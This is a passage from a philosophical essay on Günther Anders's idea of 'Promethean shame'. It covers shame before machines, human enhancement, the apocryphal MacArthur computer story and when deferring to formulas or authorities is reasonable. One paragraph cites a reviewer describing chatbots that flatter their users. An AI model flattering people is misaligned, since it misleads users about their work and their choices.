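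Anders described a man learning a job on an assembly line, who has to concentrate as hard as he can on becoming automatic. A violinist also practises until his movements come naturally, but he makes the violin part of his own body, whereas the worker must make himself an organ of the machine. Once the worker succeeds, he stops noticing himself. He notices himself again only when he misses his grip, because the belt runs too fast, he has an itch or his mind wanders, and he then sees himself as the part that failed.

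According to Anders, this man judges himself by the machine's standard, as a loyal party member judges himself by the party's and even feels guilty of what it accuses him of. He cannot identify with the clumsy creature at the belt, because a moment ago he was a working component and still wants to be one, but he cannot deny that the creature is himself. This matches Anders's formula for shame, and Anders thought he could describe it only by using the word literally.

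Political Theology Network illustrates Promethean shame with Charlie Chaplin's factory worker in *Modern Times*, who cannot keep up with the assembly line. Anders used the same film to illustrate a case he rejected, in which the worker keeps making jerky, machine-like movements after he has left the machine and is horrified to find that he has become a piece of equipment. Anders wrote that no such person existed, and that the modern worker is alarmed because some of him is not yet equipment.

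Anders also looked for people who had merged with machines, and thought he had found them in jazz clubs. He called jazz "machine music" and its dances an industrial cult of Dionysus. The dancers' faces went blank, and he imagined a new shame, felt by a dancer for having a face at all. He took the ritual as a hint, though not proof, that people do not merge with their machines at work, since they would not need it if they did. The hint is weak, because people also dance to enjoy themselves.

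The assembly line is a much better example of shame before a machine. The worker judges himself by a standard in his own head, so nothing needs to look at him and the argument about staring furniture is unnecessary. But a real assembly line also has people on it, and the worker may feel ashamed because of them. If he misses a part, he makes trouble for the next man along, and the foreman may be watching. Anders, drawing on his own factory work, described how the worker stares at his hands. He then declared that anyone who denies this shame does so because admitting it would make him blush. This treats every denial as evidence of shame, even when the worker was merely annoyed.

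The concession also applies to the translator. While she only watches the model, she is in T.'s position, and by Anders's account her feeling may not be shame in the full sense. He would expect full shame later, perhaps when an agency pays her to correct the model's drafts and she becomes the slowest part of the process.

### Who does the looking

Anders's critic had assumed that shame needs an observer. Jean-Paul Sartre came close to agreeing. Zahavi explains that, for Sartre, shame is primarily shame of oneself before another person, who turns me into an object with a fixed character that I do not control. In feeling ashamed, I accept that I am what the other person sees. Sartre thought that even a favourable judgment could cause shame, because the shame comes from being an object at all. *On Shame*, a reply to Zahavi's book *Self and Other*, calls this overstated, since people are objects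 for one another in all social life and most of it is not degrading. On Sartre's account, a machine could shame someone only if it had a point of view from which a person could be an object.

Scheler was more useful to Anders. In his 1913 essay, he held that shame before oneself is as basic as shame before others. Dahlstrom (2017) sets out Scheler's explanation in *Scheler on Shame*. People have aims beyond their bodily needs, but they pursue them in bodies. A person can feel shame when he is absorbed in some higher activity and his attention is suddenly drawn back to the body carrying it out. One of Scheler's examples is a lover whose body makes him aware of his purely sensual intentions while he is expressing his devotion.

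The worker who misses his grip has a similar experience. He is absorbed in the work until his body interrupts, and then he stares at his hands. But Scheler and Anders disagreed about what the body interrupts. For Scheler it was love, art or thought, which make a person more than an animal. Anders's worker is trying to be less than a person, and his thoughts get in his way as much as his hands do. Scheler said that neither a god nor an animal could feel shame, and Anders's worker would like to become a machine so that he couldn't feel it either.

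Scheler still gave other people a role in shame. Dahlstrom argues that even private shame depends on some real or imagined dealings with others, whose place the ashamed person takes. Bernard Williams made this central to his account in *Shame and Necessity*. He thought shame always involves the idea of another's gaze, but that "the imagined gaze of an imagined other will do", in the words of a memorial address for him (quoted in Chopra, 2014, *Shame, Rage, and Fascism*).

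Montes Sánchez explains that for Williams this imagined other has to be someone the ashamed person respects, because people are not typically ashamed when those they despise think badly of them. Williams's example is Sophocles's Ajax, who has disgraced himself and asks how he can face his absent father. His wife and servants are with him, and they love him and do not condemn him, but this does not relieve his shame.

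If Williams was right, the translator can be ashamed in an empty room. She may imagine the teacher who taught her to spend an afternoon on one sentence, or the client who has been paying her for a week at a time. The model's speed gives her a reason to feel small, but she is ashamed before the people she imagines, not yet *before* the machine. Her shame is still real, and the critic was wrong to call it a delusion.

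Anders could say that she is ashamed before herself. He granted in a note that the authority before whom one feels shame is often oneself, especially in later periods of history. This is his best answer, provided that she has made the machine's standard her own. But it makes the machine only a standard by which she judges herself, and nobody feels shame before a standard, however far short of it they fall.

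Shame does not need an audience to be present. Montes Sánchez shows this with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who burns with shame about Vronsky while sitting alone on the train to St Petersburg, though she felt none while dancing with him in front of Moscow society. Political Theology Network argues that Anders had found something new because people can feel Promethean shame without any human being or god to see them, but Anna's shame shows that this cannot be what is new about it. If Promethean shame is new, it must be because of the standard that people apply to themselves.

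### What else the translator may be feeling

The translator's sinking feeling may be guilt rather than shame. Guilt concerns what somebody has done and whom it has hurt, and it usually comes with a wish to put things right. If she sent the client the model's version and charged for a week's work, she would feel guilty, and she could put this right by sending a smaller bill. If she is ashamed of being slow, she has no such wrong to put right.

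Someone may blush with embarrassment and make a joke if a colleague walks in while the finished text is on her screen, but by evening it will be a funny story. Montes Sánchez argues that being embarrassed alone makes no sense, because embarrassment is a feeling of social awkwardness and disappears once a person is sure that nobody was looking. Shame can begin when a person is alone, and it may last for years. Zahavi adds that shame, unlike embarrassment, lowers a person's overall self-esteem.

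A worker is humiliated only if someone demeans her, as her employer might by timing her against a machine in front of the whole office. She could be furious and think no worse of herself, because a person can regard a humiliation as undeserved. But it is harder to be ashamed of something while believing there is nothing wrong with it.

Envy and awe are nearer to what Anders described. A person who envies a model wants its speed for herself, as T. supposedly wanted to be a product. She can want it without thinking she is defective, much as one can envy a neighbour's garden. A person in awe of the model is hardly thinking about herself. Anders's man whispering "My God, what it can do!" could easily have been in awe.

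She may also know that she is slower without feeling ashamed, just as she knows that a calculator is better at long division. The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, whose definition Zahavi discusses, think that a person is ashamed when he seems unable to live up to a value he cares about even at a minimal level. On that view, whether she feels shame depends on what she values. If she is proud of making English jokes work in German, a faster machine gives her no reason to be ashamed, though one that is also funnier might. She is more likely to feel ashamed if she has always been proud of being quick.

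Skof (2011), in *Von der prometheischen Scham nach Günther Anders zur möglichen Emanzipation des Menschen*, suggests that a person may also be ashamed of not understanding technology well. This shame has little to do with being born. He mentions the German computing abbreviation DAU, which stands for "dumbest assumable user". Someone who feels like a DAU has fallen behind other people and would benefit from a good class.

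These feelings can mix, and the translator herself may not know which one she has. What she does next would be some evidence. If she closes the laptop when her husband comes in, she is hiding from him. Shame before the machine itself would show only if she hid her own draft from the model.

### What people will tell a machine

Experiments suggest that people hide less from machines than from one another. Audiences do matter to shame. In a study by Smith and colleagues (2002), which Zahavi describes, participants read about somebody who had done something wrong and judged how that person would feel. They expected more shame when another person had witnessed the act than when it stayed private. If the act broke the person's own standards, they also expected more shame when the person merely saw or remembered someone who would disapprove. The participants only imagined the shame, but the result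 fits Williams's account well.

Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people do a health screening with an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a human operator was. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, did less to manage the impression they made, and showed sadness more intensely. Everyone saw the same kind of figure, so the difference came from whether they thought a person was behind it.

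Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots Do Not Judge*, studied embarrassing encounters with shops and services, such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. People felt less judged by a robot than by a human employee and preferred the robot for this kind of errand. Customers also felt less judged when a robot, rather than an employee, confronted them with their own mistake.

These findings count against what Anders wrote about the eyes of things. If people naturally felt that everything they could see was looking back at them, a talking face on a screen should have made them guarded. Instead, they relaxed when they learned that nobody was behind it. Anders might reply that the experimenters forced a theory on them by telling them what was behind the screen. But customers who choose a robot over a pharmacist hold the same theory and act on it.

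These findings are much weaker evidence against Promethean shame. The participants' secrets were embarrassing for ordinary human reasons, and the machine had not outdone them at anything. Someone may describe a rash to a chatbot without embarrassment and still feel ashamed that it writes better than she does. Both studies also compared a machine with a person, so participants may still have felt some embarrassment before the machine. The customer corrected by a robot comes closest to Anders's worker, because he made a mistake in front of a machine, but his mistake was not a failure to be like the robot.

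A fairer test would have one group fail in private at something a machine does well, with a guarantee that no person would learn the result. A second group would fail at the same task beside an equally skilled person. Anders's theory implies that the first group would still feel some shame in front of the machine, and that the shame would be greater in people who have accepted the machine's performance as the standard for their own. Studies of people's self-worth after a machine outperforms them are closer to this test than studies of disclosure.

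### A machine that marks her work

The critic of 1956 objected that devices could neither see a human blemish nor judge it. Conversational models weaken both objections. If the translator pastes in her draft, the model can address her by name, point out that she misread an idiom in the third paragraph, and give her six out of ten. In practice, it has found the blemish and judged it, but this doesn't settle whether it sees the blemish as a teacher would.

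Zahavi reports the philosopher Hilge Landweer's observation that a witness of lower standing can also make a person's shame worse, if the witness expects and values that person's competence and is qualified enough to notice the failure. A model plainly meets the last condition in many kinds of work. It can write that it expected better, but the user has little reason to think it cares. Some users will respond to the words anyway. Sproull and colleagues (1996), in *When the Interface Is a Face*, found that people presented themselves in a better light to a talking face on a computer than to a plain text display, long before computers could hold a conversation.

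Scheler's account suggests why being addressed might matter. Dahlstrom describes Scheler's example of an artist's model who poses naked without shame until she notices desire in the painter's glance. She had been at ease as a model, and she might also have been at ease if she had thought of herself only as an object of desire. She feels shame when the painter shifts between regarding her as an individual and as a type, while her own sense of herself shifts the opposite way. Scheler also mentioned a patient who feels no shame as long as she thinks the doctor regards her as one more case. A pharmacy robot probably treats every customer as one more case, which may be part of why people like it. A program that remembers the translator's earlier drafts and comments on her habits no longer treats her that way. On Scheler's view, it should be better at making her ashamed, but only if she believes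 there is some regard behind the comments.

To feel ashamed when a model marks her sentence as wrong, a translator also has to believe the mark. Anders claimed that people are ashamed even when others accuse them falsely, and especially then, because in other people's eyes they really are guilty. Zahavi disagrees. He gives the example of a poor swimmer who risks his life to save a drowning woman and then hears passers-by accuse him of trying to rob her. The swimmer is more likely to be indignant than ashamed, unless the accusation makes him doubt himself. Similarly, a translator whose model marks a good sentence as wrong will probably just be irritated. But if she has come to trust the model more than her own judgment, she may start to doubt the sentence and then herself.

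Often a person is looking too. If an agency uses the scores to decide who gets work, the translator has good reason to feel exposed to the agency rather than to the machine.

A machine that grades people therefore weakens the "no eyes" objection and makes shame in front of a machine more plausible than it was at the 1942 exhibition. It also makes that shame more ordinary. A translator who blushes over a misread idiom is ashamed of a mistake that a good human editor would have caught, and she can learn the idiom. Anders's worker was ashamed that he was not part of the belt, even though it had never graded him.

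## Whether being born rather than made is a defect or a good

The shame that Anders described involves a value judgment, because a person who is ashamed of having been born thinks it is better to have been made. The shame may be sincere even if the judgment is wrong.

T.'s opinion has some merit, since a maker can plan a thing, test it and remove its faults, and nobody did this for his hands. Descartes argued that if he had been the author of his own existence, he would have given himself every perfection, which the Hannah Arendt Center essay reads as a complaint about God's manufacturing standards. But this shows only that makers often achieve what they set out to do. Nobody made T. to a specification, so he can't fall short of one the way a light bulb does when it gives no light. If a machine drills better holes than he does, he is worse at drilling holes, but that doesn't show that he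 ranks below it.

Anders was therefore right to call the ranking an error, but it doesn't follow that being born is good. People who believe this often appeal to something in human nature that they think everyone ought to leave alone, and Anders refused to make that appeal.

### No human nature to protect

Anders expected some readers to take him for a "metaphysical conservative", someone who insists that the world has a proper order and that people must keep to it. He said no position was further from his own. Kant had separated questions of what is from what ought to be, and Anders thought it useless to try to rejoin them. He thought the natural sciences had left a world indifferent to good and evil, where morality was rootless and concerned only human beings.

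Anders had called people undetermined in his early philosophy, which Bolin (2024) explains in *Unworldliness* was a "negative anthropology" that defined people by what they lack. Animals find what they need in the world they are born into, but people have to build their own world and can always rebuild it. Anders also turned this idea into a myth, which Political Theology Network retells. The gods of Molussia, the "world bakers", have finished creation and are bored with creatures that all follow their purposes. They add one more, kneaded but never baked, and give it no purpose. Anders later thought the body was rigid, but he never treated that as a reason to leave it unchanged.

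If people have no proper form, it is not obvious what is wrong with putting the pilot in the centrifuge. Anders explained his objection to taking devices as the model by comparing human engineering with advertising. Manufacturers already produced demand for their goods through their publicity departments. But a customer who had been talked into wanting something still wanted it, so the demand at least appeared to be his own. In human engineering, Anders argued, even this appearance is gone, because the requirement comes from the aircraft and the man tries to supply a body that meets it.

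The result is also much narrower than a person. A device has one job, and its users put up with its other qualities, such as the heat of a light bulb. The ideal trainee would likewise consist of a single skill, such as making a certain movement at a certain altitude within a certain time, and the rest of the man would be an attachment that nobody had managed to remove. Anders argued that people who remodel themselves in this way give up their own measure, and in doing so limit or give up their freedom.

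This is a better objection than an appeal to nature, because it doesn't depend on any view of what bodies should be like. But it assumes that freedom is worth having, which Anders had made hard to defend. In the last essay of the book, he told a fable about a ship crossing the constellation of Orion. Rules cover its cabin walls and keep life on board running smoothly, though nobody authorised the person who authorised them. Anders left readers to decide whether the rules were binding. He can therefore tell people who already want freedom that they are giving it away, but he can't prove that a contented trainee ought to want it.

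### Birth as a beginning

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, published two years after Anders's book, treated birth as a good. She began with the satellite launched in 1957. She noted that the immediate reaction was relief, rather than pride or awe, at a first step towards escaping "men's imprisonment to the earth". She saw the same desire in attempts to create life in a test tube and in plans to breed superior people from frozen germ cells. She wrote that the people of the future seemed to be rebelling against existence as "a free gift from nowhere", which they wished to exchange for something they had made themselves. She did not doubt that they could do this, but she considered whether they should to be a political question, and she did not want to leave it to scientists or professional politicians.

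Unlike T., the person Arendt described wants to be his own work, and she doesn't suggest that he is ashamed.

Arendt valued natality, the fact of being born, because every newcomer can begin something unexpected. She called this capacity action, and wrote that it would be "an unnecessary luxury" if people were endless copies of one model and as predictable as any other thing. This is a good answer to Anders's dying patient, who was sorry that the hospital kept no spare men. If it had an exact spare of everyone, no patient could contribute anything that a copy would not.

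Anders and Arendt could both be right, because he was describing how people feel about their birth and she was explaining its value. The Hannah Arendt Center essay, however, treats his idea as a rival to everything she wrote about natality.

Suppose a couple having fertility treatment can pay a clinic to alter an embryo. One change would spare the child a muscle-wasting disease, and another would make her taller than either parent. Arendt's account of birth gives little reason to object to either change, because she values the newcomer's unpredictability, however the child was conceived. The tall daughter is still a stranger to her parents when she is born, and she may do something with her life that astonishes them. Arendt's argument would count against producing a thousand copies of her, or against a design so complete that her parents knew in advance what she would do.

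Arendt did not defend a fixed human nature either. She thought that only a god could define one, and that people who moved to another planet and lived under conditions they had largely made themselves would still be human.

### What a designed child might resent

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, considered the daughter's point of view. He argued that people distinguish between what has grown and what somebody has made, and rely on that distinction when they think of themselves as authoring their own lives. Parents who choose a trait follow their own preferences, as they might with an object, but once the child is a person, their preference becomes an expectation of her. She can argue with her parents about piano lessons, but not with a demand they built into her body before she was a person. Habermas feared that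 she would come to see her body as something made, instead of simply living in it, and that she and her parents could not be equals in the usual way.

T. wanted to be a product, and Habermas describes what that might feel like. Being designed might not cure the shame under Anders's own theory, because a designed child has no more control over her design than T. had over his birth.

Habermas would let the parents prevent the disease, because a doctor can reasonably presume that the child will later agree. He also thought a stronger immune system and a longer life were consistent with the aims of healing. Her height is different, because the parents have no such reason to presume her consent.

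Critics have accused Habermas of believing that genes determine a person's life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they have misread him by concentrating on empirical conditions and on means and ends. Habermas did say that his worry did not depend on how much genes determine, because the harm would come from people knowing they had been designed. But the harm would then depend on how they react to that knowledge, and Habermas himself asked whether it need matter to them. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* questions the distinction between the grown and the made. A genome is only a record of what happened to reproduce successfully, so it is hard to see why having grown should make it special.

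In *The Case Against Perfection*, the American political philosopher Sandel (2004) raised two objections to the argument that designing children violates their right to an open future. The first is that no child chooses her own genes, since they are left to chance if her parents don't design her. This is true, but an undesigned child's genes were not chosen to meet anyone's expectations. A girl who is tall by chance need not wonder whether her parents chose her height so that she would play basketball. The second objection is harder to answer. A child's right to an open future cannot explain unease about adults who alter themselves, because they have no designer to resent.

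### A gift without a giver

Sandel thought the trouble lay in the parents' attitude. People's talents are not entirely their own doing, so he wanted people to regard them as gifts. Parents who design a child try to master the mystery of birth, and lose what the theologian William F. May called an "openness to the unbidden". Sandel also called this ambition Promethean, but his diagnosis is almost the reverse of Anders's, because the parents he describes refuse to give way to anything, while Anders's engineer gives way to a machine. Sandel wrote that the problem was "the drive to mastery" and not "the drift to mechanism".

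The history of growth hormone fits Sandel better. Regulators approved it in the 1980s for children with a hormone deficiency. By 1996, Sandel reports, 40 per cent of prescriptions were for unapproved uses, as doctors treated children whose shortness had no medical cause. The manufacturer Eli Lilly later won approval for its use in healthy children whose expected adult height was in the lowest one per cent. When some children grow taller, others become relatively short, and their parents may want the drug as well. These parents are comparing their children with other children, not with a device.

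The idea that life is a gift is a useful warning to ambitious parents, but it isn't enough to settle what they may change. Sandel approved of medicine because it allows natural capacities to flourish. He also thought everyone would welcome a gene therapy for age-related muscle loss, though ageing is as much a part of what people are given as their height. If people may refuse that part of the gift, they need more than gratitude to decide which parts to keep.

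Another of Sandel's worries bears more directly on shame. In a passage that Macmillan reprinted, he imagined that bioengineering had made the myth of the self-made man come true. People would then see their talents as achievements they were responsible for, and their humility and solidarity would suffer. This could make something like Promethean shame ordinary. In a class where most parents had paid for improvements, a short boy might be ashamed of having been born rather than made, though he would feel this shame in front of his classmates rather than machines.

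### Wanting more of the life one has

People who favour enhancement can answer that the wish for it has nothing to do with shame. A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure does not do so because he envies machines. Parents who have their child vaccinated make her more resistant to measles than she was at birth, but this does not mean they despise birth. A woman of eighty may hope for twenty more healthy years because she likes the life she was born into and wants to finish a book or see her grandchildren grow up.

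Defenders of parental choice also appeal to things people already accept. Habermas quotes the legal scholar John Robertson, who asked why genetic improvement should be less legitimate than tutors, training camps and growth hormones. He also quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that if genes and environment are about equally important, attempts to change either deserve similar scrutiny. Agar contrasted the old eugenics, in which the state tried to produce citizens from a single mould, with a liberal version in which parents would follow their own values.

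Habermas replied that a child can later take issue with her upbringing, but not with her genes. He was only partly right. A woman whose parents spoke Finnish to her for her first five years can't undo that either, and hardly anybody would say that it made her less the author of her life. It is more troubling when parents want something very particular from the child, which they can pursue through piano lessons as well as through genetic modification.

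Anders's own premise that nothing is good merely because it exists helps the defenders. If it is true, the fact that people usually die before a hundred is no reason why they should. Anders did distinguish human engineering from medicine. He thought human engineering aimed to overthrow the body's existing order, and to do so again for every new device. But he did not regard that order as binding, so he could not condemn a change just for being radical.

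Arendt suspected that the hope of living far beyond a hundred came from a wish to escape the human condition. She called this only a suspicion, and the woman of eighty is a fair answer to it. Arendt's idea of natality suggests a stronger objection to much longer lives, which is that old people who stayed on indefinitely might leave newcomers less room to begin anything. That worry about jobs, property and political power is serious whether or not the people who want longer lives are happy to have been born.

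### One implant, two patients

Wanting a machine in one's body need not involve shame either. In a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center essay, Anders recalled traveling home from France at fifteen, around the end of the First World War, and seeing a row of soldiers on a railway platform who had lost their legs. Somebody had leaned them against the wall to wait for their train. If one of those men wanted steel legs, it was so that he could walk.

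A brain implant that improves memory is a less obvious case. Two fifty-year-old insurance clerks might ask a surgeon for the same implant. The first wants to follow the plots of novels again and stop forgetting people's names. The second wants it because the firm's new software presents cases faster than he can keep them in his head, and he has begun to think of himself as the faulty part. Anders's objection applies to him because the software sets the target for his memory, and the next version will set another. The first clerk can decide for herself when her memory is good enough.

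Anders might say that the clinic's publicity department had produced her wish too. Perhaps it had, in which case she should be careful with her money, but her wish was still to remember novels.

It may help to imagine that the device has disappeared. She would still want a better memory, but he might not bother with the operation. The test also works for the centrifuge, since few people would train in one if there were no aircraft to fly. But the test is too broad. A short-sighted man who only wants to visit his sister, and buys glasses just to pass his driving test, is also adapting his eyes to a machine.

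Unlike the driver, the colleague believes that a mind ought to work like the software, and he would feel inferior to it even when his speed made no difference to anyone. Somebody who wishes to be a device wants a machine's qualities whether or not he has any use for them. Anders needs this distinction, because without it he would have to condemn spectacles too. But he can't draw it while insisting, as he did about the trainee, that only the fact counts, not the reasons. The surgeon performs the same operation on both clerks, so somebody would have to ask them why they wanted it. The colleague might say that he was afraid of losing his job, which could also be true.

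## Handing a decision to a machine: surrender or good judgment

T. only looked at machines. For a case in which people handed a decision to one, Anders chose that of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. In the tenth section of *Über prometheische Scham*, the German original of the essay, Anders wrote that his earlier examples were all anonymous and that he wanted at least one humiliation that was an identifiable historical event.

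### The general and the "electric brain"

As Anders told it, MacArthur proposed measures at the beginning of the war that might have set off a third world war. Others took the decision from him and gave it to a computer, which Anders called by the English name "electric brain", rather than making it themselves or passing it to someone with better political or moral judgment. They wanted the final decision to be objective, and Anders remarked that people now accept only the statements of objects as objective. They had no particular doubts about MacArthur's intelligence, but took the decision from him because his brain was merely human.

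The machine could use only what people could quantify, so its operators fed it figures on the American and enemy economies. They entered deaths and devastated countries as profits or losses. Nobody asked whether the war would be just, and Anders joked that such a question would have given the machine an electrical twisting of the bowels. Within seconds, the machine calculated that the war would be a losing business and a catastrophe for the American economy, and MacArthur did not get his way.

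Anders admitted that this was very lucky, perhaps for all humanity, because the computer's answer was more humane than the general's. He still called it the most momentous defeat that humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had never before trusted a thing with a verdict on their history, and possibly on their survival. For him, the humiliation lay in asking a thing and waiting for its answer, even if the answer was merciful. If the computer had approved the plan, MacArthur would have been just as powerless, because he would have gone to war with its permission.

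Anders thought that people who consult a machine in this way treat their own competence to decide their problems as worthless beside the machine's ability to calculate. He thought they also leave out every problem that nobody can calculate. The officials believed they were consulting the computer out of extreme conscientiousness, but by turning to it they had already given up the moral questions.

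### What happened in 1951

Anders called the affair an open secret and gave no source for it. The documented quarrel involved no computer. After Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950 and drove back MacArthur's forces, MacArthur pressed for permission to bomb China. President Harry Truman refused because he feared a wider war, and MacArthur took the dispute to the public. Klein's *MacArthur vs. Truman* (2016) describes how MacArthur set out his disagreement in a letter to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives. Truman wrote in his diary on 6 April 1951, "This looks like the last straw." He considered the letter "rank insubordination" and dismissed MacArthur five days later.

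So a man overruled MacArthur, and the quarrel was about the danger of a larger war and whether a general or a president should decide. Senators then questioned MacArthur about his plan. Time magazine reported that he wanted to blockade and bomb China and to "unleash" the forces of Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, but thought an American ground invasion unnecessary and wrong. Senator Theodore Green asked whether the United States would then have to act without the United Nations. Nobody could answer that from an economic table, and it is just the kind of question Anders thought had disappeared.

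Anders hedged mainly about what happened to MacArthur afterwards. He wrote that MacArthur became president of an office-machine company, a climax one would sooner expect from a novelist, and thought this was probably not chance. If he were writing the novel, he would have MacArthur take the job for revenge, since only there could he give orders to the machines that had disgraced him. Anders left open whether this was still fact or already what he called, in English, "Philosophy Fiction", and he ended by describing the history of the humiliation as at least a hypothetical one. In a note continuing the plot, MacArthur discovers that he cannot run a company without computers' verdicts either, and the machines have plenty of opportunity to gloat.

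The company was Remington Rand, which made typewriters and the early UNIVAC computer. MacArthur became chairman of its board, at $100,000 a year according to Time, while James Rand was its president. The dates do not fit the revenge story, since Rand was already talking about hiring MacArthur one day after the dismissal. A news report of 13 April 1951, reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *50 years ago*, quotes Rand as saying the night before that MacArthur would join the firm as a director within ninety days. Later that spring, according to Time's *The MacArthur Hearing*, MacArthur paid Rand a social call in Connecticut. When a reporter got into MacArthur's office and asked about the new job, he answered, "I'm doing fine, sir; I like it fine."

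Remington Rand was also involved in a real case of people rejecting a computer's forecast. On election night in 1952, it used a UNIVAC to predict the presidential result for CBS television. From the early returns, the program calculated a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. The polls had suggested a close race, so the company's staff did not believe the result, adjusted the program and gave viewers a more cautious forecast. Eisenhower won by a landslide, and a company spokesman had to explain on air what the staff had done.

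There is a similar story about Vietnam. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) finds the most prominent version in Harry Summers's study of the war. In 1969, officials of the new Nixon administration enter data on population, national product, tanks, ships and aircraft into a Pentagon computer and ask when America will win. It answers almost at once, "You won in 1964!" This story is also apocryphal, but the people who passed it on as a bitter joke understood what the data left out.

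Anders's defence of exaggeration does not help him much here. He used MacArthur because he wanted a documented case, and he claimed that humanity was degrading itself in this representative way for the first time. But the event did not happen, so it cannot have been the first. Political Theology Network's essay on Anders and the soul nevertheless retells the story as history, and even mentions the "resulting damage and death", although in Anders's version the computer's answer was no.

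Even as fiction, the story does not connect shame with deference. The officials who defer to the computer are not ashamed. Anders wrote that humanity, for the first time, felt no shame at shaming itself in public. MacArthur has something to be ashamed of, but he does not defer. His superiors impose the verdict on him, and he wants revenge. Anders also described the shame of a reader who realises that he may owe his life to a machine's refusal. He explained in a note that this is shame *about* Promethean shame, and perhaps the first corrective to it. Such shame would make people less willing to hand over the next decision.

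### The argument in four steps

Together with the rest of the essay, the story gives Anders an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. People rank the machine above themselves.
2. They feel their inferiority as a personal defect and are ashamed of it.
3. Because they are ashamed, they let the machine decide.
4. Because the machine decides, they stop asking what it cannot compute.

Someone who thinks a machine is more likely to be right has a reason to let it decide, whether or not she is ashamed. Anders's officials act on that reason, because they want an objective answer. Anders could reply that shame explains why they value objectivity so highly. That is possible, but he would have to show it, and people had good reasons to want objective answers long before computers. A merchant who checked his weights against the town's standard, for example, was protecting himself from his own bias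 and from other people's suspicion.

People who rank a machine above themselves may mean that it calculates better or that it judges better. A computer can be better at arithmetic without being any better at deciding whether to bomb China. Anders merged the two with a pun on the German verb *rechnen*, which means both to calculate and to count. He had humanity declare that because it calculates worse than its machines, it does not count. The pun is good satire, but if officials really reason like that, they have misunderstood what the machine is good at. A patient colleague could correct that mistake, whereas Anders thought shame was much harder to talk people out of.

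The most convincing part of the argument is the claim that people stop asking questions that numbers can't answer, but it is also the part that depends least on machines. A hospital that judges its wards by how quickly patients leave may forget to ask whether they were frightened, even if staff record the figures by hand. Using a machine doesn't make this loss inevitable either, since officials could use a computer to estimate what a war would cost and still debate whether it was just.

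### Writers who think AI has proved Anders right

Several recent writers believe that artificial intelligence supports Anders's view. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* quotes the American writer Nicholas Carr on Anders's account of a man who feels half creeped out and half ashamed in front of a computing machine. Carr considers this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people encounter generative AI. In an endorsement reproduced by the bookseller Thalia (2025), the philosopher Yuk Hui writes that Promethean shame "becomes increasingly apparent" now that many people expect AI to surpass them soon.

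Political Theology Network's essay on the soul claims that in front of ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, "we go blank" and defer almost automatically to something we consider more accurate, faster and better. *Technological Totalitarianism*, from the same publisher, points to programs that decide job applications, act as therapists and make life-and-death decisions. It argues that people now measure their worth by the speed and precision of such systems, and hand over the moral burden of deciding along with the work.

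These writers may well be right about how much people hand over to machines, but most of the motives they mention are not shame. Hui's reason is a belief about what machines will be able to do. The essay on the soul ends its list of the machine's attractions with "and certainly: easier", and people can want to save effort without feeling inferior. *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes a line from Anders in which computers take over responsibility while people stand by "with as much gratitude as triumph". People who are grateful to be rid of a hard decision are relieved, and they can get the same relief by leaving it to a committee or a coin toss.

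A RealClearBooks reviewer describes another of Anders's ideas, called "cozification" in the English translation, which means making something radically alien seem familiar. The reviewer's modern example is chatbots flattering their users. Flattery is an unlikely source of shame, so if users follow a chatbot's advice because it is pleasant to talk to, their reason for deferring is nearly the opposite of the one Anders gave.

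### Meehl's formulas

In 1954, two years before Anders's book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know whether experts who study a person and form a judgment predict that person's behaviour better than a formula does. He found about twenty studies that compared the two in predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violations. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. A clerk with a table could have added up the scores without a computer.

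Later work supported Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. A formula's main advantage is that it gives each fact the same weight every time, while an expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next.

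This changes how we might read Anders's complaint about human competence. Suppose a parole board knows that a simple table predicts reoffending better than its members do, but ignores the table because it prefers to rely on human insight. Some prisoners who could safely have gone home will stay in prison because the board trusted its own judgment. If any members should feel ashamed, it is for keeping those people in prison, and hardly because a table predicts better than they do.

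Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined one that gave a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema that evening. If the professor had just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula. But experts often overrule formulas because of special circumstances, most of which matter less than the experts think.

### Reasons to defer

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when it is reasonable to put somebody else's judgment in place of one's own. He held that an authority is normally justified by serving the people who follow it. They must be more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to get home alive has reason to avoid avalanches, and if the mountain warden judges slopes better than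 she does, she should stay off the slope he has closed.

Raz also argued that the warden's order should replace her own judgment of the snow, rather than be weighed against it. If he is more reliable than she is, and she cannot tell when he is wrong, she will probably make things worse whenever she overrides his order. Raz allowed an exception for mistakes that are obvious without working through the whole problem again. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny.

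Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, a person may take a belief on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by figuring it out herself. Zagzebski saw no loss of autonomy in this, because the person relies on her own faculties, which she trusts, to conclude that somebody else's are more reliable on the subject.

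Raz and Zagzebski were writing about authority among people, and a program's output isn't exactly an order or a belief. But their arguments depend on whether following a source serves the follower's own reasons, and it can do so even if the source isn't a person. They also describe a kind of deference that Anders left out. The man in his essay who deserts to the devices judges himself by their standard and despises himself for falling short. The hiker keeps her own aim and uses the warden to reach it, and if he started closing safe slopes, she would have a reason to stop listening to him.

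### A vet and a hundred dogs

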